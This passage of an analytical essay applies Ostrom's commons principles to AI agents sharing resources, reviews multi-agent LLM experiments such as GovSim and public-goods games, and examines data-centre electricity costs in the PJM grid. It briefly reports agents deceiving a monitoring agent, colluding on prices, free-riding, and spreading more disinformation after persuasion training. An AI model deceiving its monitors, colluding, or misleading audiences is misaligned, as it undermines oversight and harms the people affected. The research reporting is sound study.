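The best-known test was a plan for a new stretch of the M4 motorway across protected wetlands near Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed the road, and in 2019 First Minister Mark Drakeford cancelled it. He cited the cost as well as the damage to the wetlands, so it is hard to tell how much Howe's objections mattered.

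In March 2026 a committee of the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, published *Fit for the Future?*, a review of the commissioner and the law that created the post. The review calls the results mixed. The Auditor General had found that the law was changing conversations and some decisions but not producing the "system-wide change" it was meant to produce. Witnesses pointed out that nobody had successfully used the law to challenge a public body's decision. One reason is that many of its duties concern procedure, so a council that can show it considered future people may still decide against them.

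The commissioner's effect is difficult to measure because Brexit and the pandemic changed Welsh policy over the same years. The office is also tiny. One witness compared its £1.6 million annual budget with public spending of almost £30 billion.

The committee recommended that the next Welsh government consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court. Some of those bodies, and the commissioner's supporters elsewhere, feared that penalties would turn willing cooperation into compliance. The committee also wanted ministers to consider letting the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner. Accounting rules had kept the office from saving money for its reviews, and the committee considered this restriction a threat to the commissioner's independence.

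Stronger proxies have not lasted long. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 who could delay bills by demanding time to comment on them. When his term ended five years later, parliament did not replace him, and it later abolished the post. Hungary's commissioner, who took office in 2008, could investigate environmental complaints and try to have harmful decisions suspended. From 2012 the government reduced the role to that of a deputy ombudsman with weaker powers. Two cases can't establish a rule, but both commissioners depended on a parliament that had little to lose by getting rid of them, because future people cannot vote.

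### A proxy for one rival among several

Even a proxy with a secure job and a veto may restrain only one competitor. Suppose one of the four factories in the first section appoints a proxy who makes it count all the harm to people downstream. That factory cuts its discharge from 9 units to 4, while its rivals still discharge 9 each. The harm to people downstream falls only from 180 to 155. The rivals, which benefit from the cleaner water, now earn 18.5 each, while the factory with the proxy earns 1. Its owners would be under pressure to dismiss the proxy or sell to a rival.

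In an open-access whale hunt, a proxy for one company would achieve nothing in the long run. If the proxy kept ten boats in port, whales would become easier to find, and other companies would send out ten more boats. The two unbound players in the partial vote had a similar advantage because they could take the units the other three left.

A proxy therefore needs influence over a decision that binds all the rivals, as Australia had over mining in Antarctica. If Australia had been able to bar only its own companies, companies from other countries could still have mined there.

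## Ostrom's conditions for shared resources, applied to AI agents and the people they affect

Rivals sometimes agree on a rule that binds them all without waiting for a government to impose one. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied long-lasting agreements, some centuries old, among people who shared Swiss pastures, Japanese forests, and irrigation canals in Spain and the Philippines. The rules varied from place to place, but these agreements had eight conditions in common, the last of which applies only to larger systems. Most of the examples below come from Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people.

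| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Since 1483, buying land in Törbel has not given a newcomer any right to the shared pasture |
| Fitting rules: limits suit local conditions, and those who gain more contribute more | A Törbel family may send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it can feed through the winter |
| A say in the rules: most people affected by the rules can help change them | Törbel's citizens vote on the village statutes, and its cattle owners elect the officials who run the pasture |
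| Accountable monitors: those who watch for cheating are users or answer to them | A local Törbel official fines families that send too many cows and keeps half the money |
| Graduated penalties: punishment starts small and grows | In Japanese mountain villages, a first offence might cost some sake, while the worst could lead to banishment |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Farmers in Valencia take quarrels over water to a court that meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral |
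| Freedom to organise: the government accepts the users' right to make rules | Swiss authorities recognise the associations that run the pastures |
| Nesting: small groups belong to larger ones | Spanish irrigators organise at three or four levels, within local, regional and national government |

Ostrom called the list speculative, but she had an explanation for it. Most people will keep to a limit if they are confident that others do too, and monitoring gives them that confidence. A light penalty is often enough for a first offence, because the offender learns that cheats get caught and the neighbours hear about it.

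Some rules take almost no effort to monitor. In the 1970s the fishermen of Alanya, in Turkey, began settling fights over the best fishing spots by drawing lots each September and moving one spot along every day. If someone takes a good spot out of turn, the fisherman whose turn it is finds him there. In 1983 there were 37 boats for 34 spots, so a few had to wait. The rotation decides where people fish but not how much they catch, and SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* found too little evidence to judge how the fishery has done since.

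### How well the conditions hold up

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, 2010) checked Ostrom's list against 91 later studies. For 77 cases, they recorded which conditions a community met and whether it had managed its forest, fishery or other resource successfully over the long term. They split each of three conditions into two parts.

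| Condition | Successes where it was met | Successes where it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the group | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Limits that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| A say in the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
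| Monitors accountable to users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated penalties | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Freedom to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nesting | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

For each condition, communities that met it did better than those that did not. The evidence was strongest for accountable monitors and proportional benefits, and weakest for nesting. Whom the monitors answered to mattered more than whether a community had monitors. Of the ten communities that failed despite having monitors, only one had monitors who were accountable to the users.

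Depending on the condition, only 22 to 63 cases were reported in enough detail to judge whether it was met. Researchers who had Ostrom's list in mind may also have been biased toward confirming it, although the 31 studies that never mentioned the list supported it at least as well as the 60 that did.

The cause of the success is less clear. Cox and colleagues cite Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor, who argue that Ostrom's successful groups were all communities of "mutually vulnerable actors". People who need one another for many things may find it easier both to meet the conditions and to look after a forest. If so, applying the conditions to a group of strangers would achieve less than the table suggests. Several studies in the review also found that cooperation weakened when markets made people less dependent on the local resource.

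### When software runs the pumps

The people in these cases mostly lived beside the resource and decided for themselves how much to take. A company can now leave such decisions to an LLM agent, a large language model set up to take actions over many steps. Suppose 20 companies each use an agent to control a pump on the same aquifer, and the companies agree to take 50 units of water a day each, or 1,000 in total.

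The first difficulty is that companies can copy software. If the agreement gives every agent an equal share, a company that starts 19 more copies of its agent holds 20 of the 39 shares and gets 513 units a day instead of 50. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Japanese villages solved a similar problem by giving forest rights to households. A large family got no more than a small one, and no household could split in two without the village's permission. The companies could likewise attach each share to a company or a pump, so that running more agents would not increase a company's share.

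*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes that an agent carry a digital credential showing who authorised it and what it may do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, makes a broader case for systems that tie an agent's actions to a person or company. A credential can show who is responsible for an agent, but not whether two companies secretly have the same owner.

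Existing registers fall well short of this. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than 770,000 registered accounts, of which about 12 percent were active during one study. A data breach there exposed 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords, so anyone who held one could have acted in the agent's name.

An inspector could monitor the agents' water use by reading the meters on their 20 pumps. A person could not check every decision, because 20 agents that each adjust a pump once a minute make 28,800 decisions a day. Speed is a greater problem where agents trade something that exists only as data, because they may do the damage before anyone looks.

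The companies could use another agent as the monitor, but if one company supplied it, it would answer only to that company, like a guard whom only one farmer can dismiss. The agents being monitored might also learn to deceive it. Ruan cites research by Ying and colleagues in which deception spread among competing agents, and concludes that enforcement should not rely on agents' willingness to obey.

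Penalties are harder to apply to AI agents. In Ostrom's cases they were usually small compared with what a cheat could gain, and they worked partly because offenders cared what their neighbours thought. An agent may have no lasting reputation to protect, since its owner can replace it with a copy under a new name. A fine has to reach the owner, and if an extra unit of water is worth $10 and the fine is $5, the owner may pay the fine and take the water. The companies could put down deposits and agree on penalties that rise from a warning to a smaller share for a week, then the loss of the deposit, and finally disconnection.

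The penalties would also need to allow for leniency. During the depression of the 1930s, many people in the Japanese village of Yamanaka cut wood illegally. Inspectors saw them but kept quiet because they understood the need and expected it to pass, and the forest survived. If AI agents responded to every breach by pumping more water themselves, one faulty meter could lead them all to overpump.

Agents could settle simple disputes from their records within seconds. But rules are often ambiguous. Ostrom gave the example of an irrigation group that requires each farmer to send one person for a day's work, where somebody has to decide whether a child counts. The companies would likewise have to decide whether a firm that stores water today for use tomorrow has exceeded its limit. In Valencia the judges are chief officers of the canals, and the officer whose canal is involved takes no part in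 the decision. A dispute between two companies would also need a judge independent of both.

Agents might be better than people at adjusting limits to conditions, because they could cut every company's share within minutes of the water level falling. Alanya's fishermen needed more than ten years of trial and error to arrive at their rules. But the agents could respond only to what someone had chosen to measure, so they would miss a dry well in a nearby village unless someone added it to the companies' data.

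Few institutions of this kind exist for agents yet. Ruan checked OpenClaw, a system released in late 2025 that people use to run their own agents, against a list of 64 functions. The list is based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what a society needs to last. Public documents showed at most 19 percent of the functions in place, and most of these were technical. The exact percentage depends on Ruan's checklist.

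Governments may also have good reason to limit companies' freedom to organise through their agents, because agents that can agree on shares of water might also agree on prices. Ostrom deliberately left cartels out of her study. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion as one of three main ways groups of AI agents can fail, along with conflict and failure to coordinate.

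*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies Ostrom's conditions to a different problem, the sharing of data, trained models and computing power. In that paper, freedom to organise means legal recognition for bodies such as trusts and cooperatives. People who contribute data can belong to such a body, but people who live near a data centre may lose water to it without having contributed anything.

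### Who gets a say

Three groups have a stake in what the agents at the aquifer do. The companies that own the agents profit from the water. The companies' customers, perhaps in another country, get cheaper services. The villagers who drink from the aquifer may get nothing from the companies.

The owners have the most influence because they instruct the agents and negotiate the agreement. Customers can complain or switch to another company, but they seldom know how much water a service needs. The villagers can do neither unless they are also customers. In the first section's terms, the owners are insiders and the villagers are outsiders. The customers are affected by the price of water but do not depend on this aquifer.

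Researchers call an AI system aligned to the extent that it does what its owner or user wants. Better alignment therefore helps the villagers only if owners or users want to protect them. A perfectly aligned agent will pump all the water it legally can if that is what its company wants.

Ostrom's condition that people affected by the rules should be able to change them seems to include the villagers. But she justified it by arguing that those who use a resource know it best and can adjust the rules as it changes. In her cases, the people affected by the rules were mostly the resource's users. The comparison by Cox and colleagues is likewise evidence that giving insiders a say helps to preserve a resource, but it did not test what happens when outsiders get a say.

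How votes are counted also matters. If each agent had one vote, companies could gain votes by copying their agents. One vote per company would leave the villagers out. If the village received votes alongside the 20 companies and a rule needed a three-quarters majority, the village would need seven votes to block any rule it disliked. With six, it couldn't stop a rule that all the companies supported, because they would hold 20 of the 26 votes.

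The power to veto a rule protects the villagers only if nobody may pump until there is an agreement. If pumping is already legal, vetoing a limit leaves the companies free to take what they like, much as the power to veto new marine reserves protects krill fishing near Antarctica.

A formal vote may also give people little influence. Cox and colleagues mention a village in Tanzania whose residents all belonged to the assembly that managed their grazing land, but the assembly was ineffective and the management failed. Other critics they cite warn that powerful local people or officials can take over a body that looks participatory. The companies could take control unintentionally if their AI agents renegotiated the limits every hour, because villagers who met once a month would always be discussing outdated rules.

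One way around this is to let people vote on the total amount of water that can be taken and the lowest acceptable water level, and let the agents adjust the companies' shares within those limits. The village could also have its own agent to follow the negotiations and warn people when they needed to act. This agent would be a proxy like the ones in the previous section, and would need the backing of a vote or a legal right to make the companies listen.

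### Agreements that last but harm outsiders

The main criticism of Ostrom's list is that it describes institutions that last, which are not necessarily fair. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, a summary from the research centre she co-founded, judges success by whether an institution helps sustain the resource and survives across generations. An institution can do both while treating outsiders badly.

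Keeping people out is one of Ostrom's conditions. In Törbel, newcomers could use the pasture only if the villagers chose to admit them. Some Japanese villages gave almost every household political rights and access to the forest, but others limited these rights to a smaller group. Alanya's fishermen can join the rotation only if they know the names and positions of the fishing spots, which they learn by working with people who already fish there.

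Exclusion of this kind denies outsiders a benefit in order to protect the resource, since a pasture open to every newcomer might soon have no grass. But grazing at Törbel did no major harm to people in the next valley, and Ostrom chose her cases partly for that reason. She studied groups of 50 to 15,000 people who could harm one another, and left out situations in which they could do major harm to outsiders, including one-sided pollution.

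Ostrom's evidence therefore cannot show that groups meeting her conditions will spare outsiders, and she did not claim that it could. Suppose the companies' wells are deeper than the villagers'. The companies could agree to limit their pumping so that the water stays within reach of their own wells but below the villagers'. They could share the water fairly among themselves, watch the meters and punish cheats, and the agreement might last for centuries while the villagers' wells stayed dry.

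In the first section's example of four factories on a lake, Ostrom's conditions could at best cut each factory's discharge from 9 units to 6. If outsiders were counted too, each factory could discharge only 1. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) explains the conditions as ways to reduce destructive competition within a group and favour cooperation that makes the group fitter. A group may become fitter by looking after its resource, or by letting outsiders bear the harm it causes.

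### How public law can protect outsiders

Ostrom's defenders can reply that she never expected local groups to manage entirely alone. She wrote that powerful people who gain from the current situation may block changes to the rules, and that the losers may then need outside help. Nesting the group within a larger body can provide that help if the larger body includes the people the smaller one leaves out. For example, a county government could overrule the companies on the villagers' behalf.

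Ostrom's research on groundwater beneath Los Angeles shows how law can support an agreement among rivals. By the middle of the twentieth century, pumping threatened to let seawater into some of the basins. California law encouraged users to keep pumping, because a party that openly took water for more than five years when there was no surplus could gain a right to it. In 1937 the city of Pasadena sued other pumpers in the Raymond Basin, and the court had state engineers work out how much water the basin could safely supply. Nearly all the pumpers agreed in 1943 to cut back in proportion to their past use, and the court imposed the same terms on the one that refused.

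That agreement protected many people who owned no pump, but most of them were already represented. Several of the pumpers were cities, whose residents drank the water and could vote for the city council. Companies that pump for customers elsewhere have no such link to local residents.

Public law also has to leave users free to organise, since a government strong enough to protect the villagers could also ruin a good agreement. When governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India took over village forests, they often made matters worse. They employed too few foresters and paid them so little that many took bribes, so forests that villages had guarded became open to anyone.

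Government and users can avoid some of this by dividing the work. At the aquifer, the government could set the total after counting the village's needs, and the companies could divide what remained. Their agents might do this very well, because sharing out a fixed amount is what Ostrom's conditions address most directly. The earlier fishery examples suggest that setting the right total is harder. Cox and colleagues also found weaker evidence for nesting than for any other condition.

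AI agents can act across many countries at once, which Ruan considers a serious weakness in existing rules for AI. Water use is easier to regulate than the agents, because the pump has to stay where the water is and a county can meter it no matter where the agent runs. But the county may hesitate to set a strict limit if the company can build its next site somewhere more lenient.

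## Experiments with AI agents that share a limited resource

Before companies let LLM agents run the pumps on a shared aquifer, they could use a simulation to find out whether the agents leave enough water. In most such experiments, a program keeps track of a stock of fish or some other resource. Each round, it tells several agents how much is left, each agent replies with the amount it wants, and the program subtracts the total and lets the remainder regrow. In some versions, the agents can also talk, punish one another or write rules.

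### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation on which several later experiments are based. Five copies of one language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

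If five agents take 10 tons each, they leave 50 tons in the lake, which then double to 100. If each tries to take 12, the lake is empty in the third month. Agents that keep to 10 tons a month get 120 tons each over 12 months, six times the 20 tons each would get by emptying the lake at once.

Piatti and colleagues also wrote versions about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, with the same arithmetic. They ran each version five times with each model. GPT-4o kept the resource going for 12 months in 53 percent of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47 percent, GPT-4-turbo in 40 percent, Qwen-110B in 20 percent and GPT-4 in 7 percent. Eight weaker models did not do so in any run.

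The weaker models seem to have failed mainly because they could not work out the consequences of their catch. Models that did better on separate tests of this reasoning also kept the lake stocked for longer. When the researchers gave the agents a note saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, the average run lasted four months longer. The note was intended to make agents ask "what if everybody did that?", but it also gave them a limit they would otherwise have had to calculate. When agents could not talk to each other, the four most successful models overused the resource by about 22 percent more.

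*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 survived every time, and nine other models never did. In groups that mixed models, GPT-4o-mini took 20 tons in the first month but cut back once the DeepSeek agents had explained the problem. A group of four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived all three runs despite this early overfishing. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted the year, and with three, the fish stock collapsed before discussion could help.

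### Whether more capable models cooperate more

Better reasoning would correct poor foresight, but a model that reasons well may also notice that it can gain at the others' expense. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Corrupted by Reasoning* with a game in which agents contribute to a common fund. Each of seven agents receives 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds. The program multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally. If all seven share one fund, each token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that contributed it, so a selfish agent contributes nothing. Yet if everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

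Agents running Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in an earlier experiment. Those running o1-mini, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, contributed 5.4 on average, and 69 percent of their contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. Some of o1-mini's written explanations included an explicit statement that contributing nothing would maximise the agent's own payoff.

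Other reasoning models behaved differently. One setting of o3-mini contributed about 11 tokens and never free-rode. Two of the results for reasoning models come from a single run each, and all of these models date from early 2025 or before. Still, the experiment is good evidence that better reasoning does not guarantee cooperation. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) draws the same conclusion from earlier work.

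In each round, the agents could join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Most of the more cooperative models joined it nearly every time, as people had. But people punished more often than they rewarded, while every model preferred rewards. Each token spent on a reward gives the receiver one token, while each token spent on punishment takes three from a free rider, so these agents made little use of their strongest deterrent.

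### Rules that agents write for themselves

Unlike Ostrom's villagers, the agents in these games cannot change their rules, which the researchers chose. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents at a GovSim lake propose laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law could limit catches, fine members, move savings between them or expel someone. Each agent also needed 7 units a round to avoid starving, so the scores are not directly comparable with GovSim's.

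Rehm tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, though none of them is among the strongest of late 2026. The lake could at first supply 50 units a round, more than the 35 the agents needed. No agent starved during the 12 rounds in 52.5 percent of runs without laws and 75 percent of runs with them. The improvement could be due to chance, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Rehm made.

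In the hardest version, the lake's sustainable yield fell to 28 units. At least one agent starved in 97.5 percent of the runs with laws and in every run without them. The agents often proposed to expel a member, but only 1.6 percent of these proposals passed when the preview of the law identified the member who would be expelled.

Two changes each raised the success rate in this version to 27.5 percent, or 11 of 40 runs. The first gave the group a reserve of 100 units, which it could share out by law, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The second let the models reason at length, and all 11 successful groups had reduced their membership. Rehm's main score counts starvation but not expulsion, so a group can succeed by expelling a member.

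### When too many agents arrive at once

Too many electric cars may arrive at a shared charging station at the same time, although they don't use it up. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied this problem with seven agents and a resource that can serve *C* of them in each round. The agents don't know *C* or how many agents there are.

Each agent uses a small language model to continue a list of how many agents asked for the resource in recent rounds. A program that does have access to *C* converts the model's prediction into a probability *f* that there will be room. The agent then asks for the resource with probability *pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), where *p* is a setting between 0 and 1. If *f* is 80 percent, an agent with *p* = 1 asks 80 percent of the time, and one with *p* = 0, which does the opposite of what the forecast suggests,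 asks 20 percent of the time.

When the requests fit within *C*, the agents that asked gain a point and the rest lose one. When too many ask, those that asked lose a point and the rest gain one. Johnson compared five kinds of population over 500 rounds:

| Population | Overload when *C* is well below half the number of agents | Overload when *C* is well above half |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agents that toss a weighted coin | Lowest | Higher than for the adaptive, diverse agents |
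| Identical models that adjust *p* | Highest | Higher than for the adaptive, diverse agents |
| Different models with *p* fixed at 1 | In between | In between |
| Different models that adjust *p* | High | Close to zero |
| The same, but also forming groups with similar *p* | High, but lower than without groups | Low, but usually higher than without groups |

The ranking changed when *C* was about half the number of agents, and Johnson found the same turning point with 11 and 15 agents. This happens because agents with a similar *p* tend to ask at the same time. In the last population, the seven agents usually split into two opposed groups of three, with one agent in neither group. Three or four agents therefore tend to ask at once, which is too many for two chargers but not for five.

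The comparison favors the simple agents because Johnson set their probability of asking to *C*/7, a ratio the other agents lack. Seven simple agents overload two chargers in about 32 percent of rounds and five chargers in about 36 percent. Johnson recommends identical cheap software for a city with seven cars and two chargers, but a city that knows both numbers could avoid overload altogether by having the cars take turns, as Alanya's fishermen do with fishing spots.

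Johnson also reports that some individuals do very well while the system fails. When the resource had room for only one agent, the last population overloaded it in 91.5 percent of rounds, yet agents with a high *p* won 84 percent of the time. Most of those wins came from staying away while others crowded in. The game awards a point for this, even though a car that avoids a full charger gets no charge.

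The models in this experiment have between 124 million and 410 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Johnson argues that this size is realistic for software running on a car or a medical device. The claim that larger models do worse rests on a companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), which used commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that study, more capable agents caused more overloads, and the agents often did worse than if they had decided by coin toss.

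### When competing for an audience harms it

In all these games, the agents mainly harm one another. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) instead examines how competition affects the people the competitors are trying to win over. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers, who each chose between two messages. The researchers then trained each model on the messages that most readers preferred and, in one version, also on the readers' comments. GPT-4o checked new messages for deception and other harms.

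The table gives some results for training that included the comments. Extra wins are the percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50%.

| Task and model | Extra wins | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
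| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The increase for Qwen's social media posts is large, about 31 more posts per thousand. The sales result is much weaker. GPT-4o checked the untrained Llama's pitches three times and got figures ranging from 1.8 to 2.5 percent, so a rise to 2.6 percent may mean little. The abstract also pairs gains in sales and votes with increases in harm that came from different training runs, which makes the trade-off look more exact than it is.

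Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56 percent of the time, so the gains from training were not limited to the simulated audience. But the harms depended on how El and Zou described the simulated readers. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased on average, while election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

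This is fairly direct evidence that training a model to win people over can harm them. It is weaker evidence about rivalry, because the readers were choosing between two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. A monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its model the same way. To measure the effect of rivalry, researchers would have to compare models trained for a company with competitors to models trained for a company without any.

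Competition can also favour less harmful behaviour. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for points by choosing posts, some of them harmful. The three agents that chose the fewest harmful posts took the top three places, and nine of the ten would have scored more without their harmful choices. However, agents chose harmful posts 63 percent of the time after the platform removed one of their posts, and 35 percent of the time after a round without a removal. The paper presents this as evidence that removals fail to deter harmful choices. But agents that often choose harmful posts also have more of them removed, which could produce the same gap even if removals had some deterrent effect.

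### Who is missing from the games

In GovSim's pollution version, factory owners spoil a river that they need themselves, and nobody lives downstream. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim's agents also all have equal rights to the resource. In that paper's experiments, one agent can seize everything left in the pool, but the weaker agents still take part. *CEO Arena* (2026) measures externalities among companies run by recent models. Replacing a simple rule-based company with one run by the model Sol raised that company's score by about $132,000 on average and lowered the whole market's by about $90,000. But these figures cover only the competing companies, not their customers or neighbours.

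Successful cooperation in such games can harm outsiders. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tend to cooperate when they can, including in a game based on Cournot's model of competing sellers. Sellers who cooperate in that game produce less and charge their customers more, as a cartel would.

A perfect GovSim score, like the agreement among the factories in the first section, shows only that those sharing the resource have stopped harming one another. It does not measure whether agents would also spare people downstream. Researchers could test this by adding a party that is harmed by every unit taken and cannot act, as Delaney and Jacobson did with students.

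### From simulated agents to deployed ones

Small changes in wording can alter the results considerably. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishing game as one about removing rubbish from a shared house, without changing the mathematics. Of the 11 models they tested on both versions, three survived every fishing run and eight survived every rubbish run. In Rehm's experiment, one added sentence could raise agents' willingness to vote for their own removal from 2.5 percent to 91 percent. A survival rate therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model. However, when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the numbers and wording of their game, Llama still mostly cooperated and o1-mini still mostly did not.

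The results may also reflect role-play. A model's training data probably includes many accounts of overfished lakes, so the model may recognise the dilemma and write what a sensible fisherman would say. An agent that runs a pump would receive meter readings and an instruction to keep costs down, with nothing to suggest a story about conservation. GovSim came closest to this in a test where a newcomer, told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare, joined four established agents. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent, even though the newcomer sometimes adapted to the group.

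The games are also short, and the shared resource recovers quickly. A GovSim lake that has fallen to 50 tons recovers in a month if nobody fishes, whereas the depleted whale population in the earlier example needs decades. Agents at the lake see the effect of overfishing almost at once. Twelve rounds would be too few to reveal the damage to a slow-growing stock or an aquifer.

These experiments are more useful for comparing arrangements, such as groups that can talk and groups that can't, than for predicting how often deployed agents will ruin a resource. Researchers still need to check the comparisons using the instructions that companies actually give their agents, because an owner who wants more of the resource can change the prompt.

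## How AI production competes with people for electricity, water and land

AI firms buy electricity from the same grids as households. Suppose a regional grid has 100 units of electricity to sell. Households spend $80 on it and AI firms spend $20, so the price is $1 per unit and households get 80 units. If AI firms raise their spending to $320 and the supply stays fixed, the price rises to $4 and the households' $80 buys 20 units. If the supply also grows to 500 units, the price falls to 80 cents and households get 100 units, more than they had at the start.

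People keep their 80 units if supply grows as fast as total spending, which here means growing to 400 units. If supply stays at 100 units, they would have to spend $1,280 to keep their 80.

This example assumes that people buy less as the price rises, but most households can't cut back very far. If people need at least 60 units, AI firms spend their $320 on the other 40, and the price reaches $8 a unit. People then pay $480 for less power than they used to get for $80. Competition for electricity therefore tends to raise household bills before anyone loses power.

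High electricity prices transfer money from customers to the owners of power plants, whereas overfishing a sea until it is empty is a loss overall. High prices also give the owners a reason to build more plants. The outcome depends on how quickly they can build and on what happens to people's incomes in the meantime.

### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, still use a small share of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that they used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, and that consumption at centres built mainly for AI grew by 50 percent. The world generated 32,402 TWh that year, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), so data centres used about 1.5 percent.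 The agency's latest outlook projects that they will use 1,000 TWh by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That would be roughly 3 percent of the total.

The new demand is concentrated in a few places. In the United States, data centres accounted for about half the growth in electricity use in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Developers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland have proposed far more data centres than the local grids can supply, though they will not build all of them.

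Electricity supply responds slowly to demand. TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids* reports that renewable power projects take one to five years to complete and that transmission lines can take three to five times longer.

### The PJM capacity auction

The region where competition for power is easiest to measure is the one run by PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. PJM pays the owners of power plants in advance to have their plants ready when demand peaks. It forecasts the peak, holds an auction to buy enough capacity to meet it, and pays every successful seller the same price. Much of the cost ends up on customers' bills. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* gives the recent prices:

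| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt per day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 |

The last three prices are the highest that regulators allowed. The capacity that PJM bought in July 2026 for 2028/29 was worth $16.4 billion at the auction price, compared with $2.2 billion for 2024/25. PJM still fell 6,831 megawatts short of the amount it needs to meet its reliability standard, and only 525 megawatts of what it bought came from new or upgraded plants (PJM 2026). So far the market looks more like the example with fixed supply than the one in which supply grows to 500.

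Joseph Bowring, whose firm Monitoring Analytics is the auction's independent monitor, told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion, or 38 percent. He put their share of the last four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46 percent. Split evenly among everyone in the region, the $6.3 billion would be about $94 a person for the year, though businesses, including the data centres, pay part of it.

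Data centres can account for a much larger share of the cost of capacity than of the demand, because their demand raises the price for everyone. Suppose PJM could buy 95 units at $100 each without data centres but needs 100 units with them, and the last few come from an expensive plant that raises the price of every unit to $160. The bill rises from $9,500 to $16,000. Data centres use 5 percent of the capacity, but the $6,500 they add is 41 percent of the bill.

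Customers are also paying for data centres that do not exist yet, because PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centres, and Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of this was for unbuilt ones. Some may never open, but if PJM waited until they opened to buy capacity, it might not have enough power for them or anyone else.

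The $6.3 billion estimate warrants caution. Phillips, in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, an opinion newsletter, points out that it was preliminary and that Bowring has long wanted a separate auction for data centres. PJM adds that some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, so their customers do not pay the auction price on all their capacity. But the price limit hides some of the pressure. In PJM's simulation, the auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the limit.

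Others blame PJM more than the data centres. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that errors in the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on data centres and the power they use. Both explanations could be right, because a badly designed auction makes any growth in demand more expensive. The shortage would still be hard to explain without data centres. PJM's 2025 forecast was for peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of those, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

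### When new demand lowers prices

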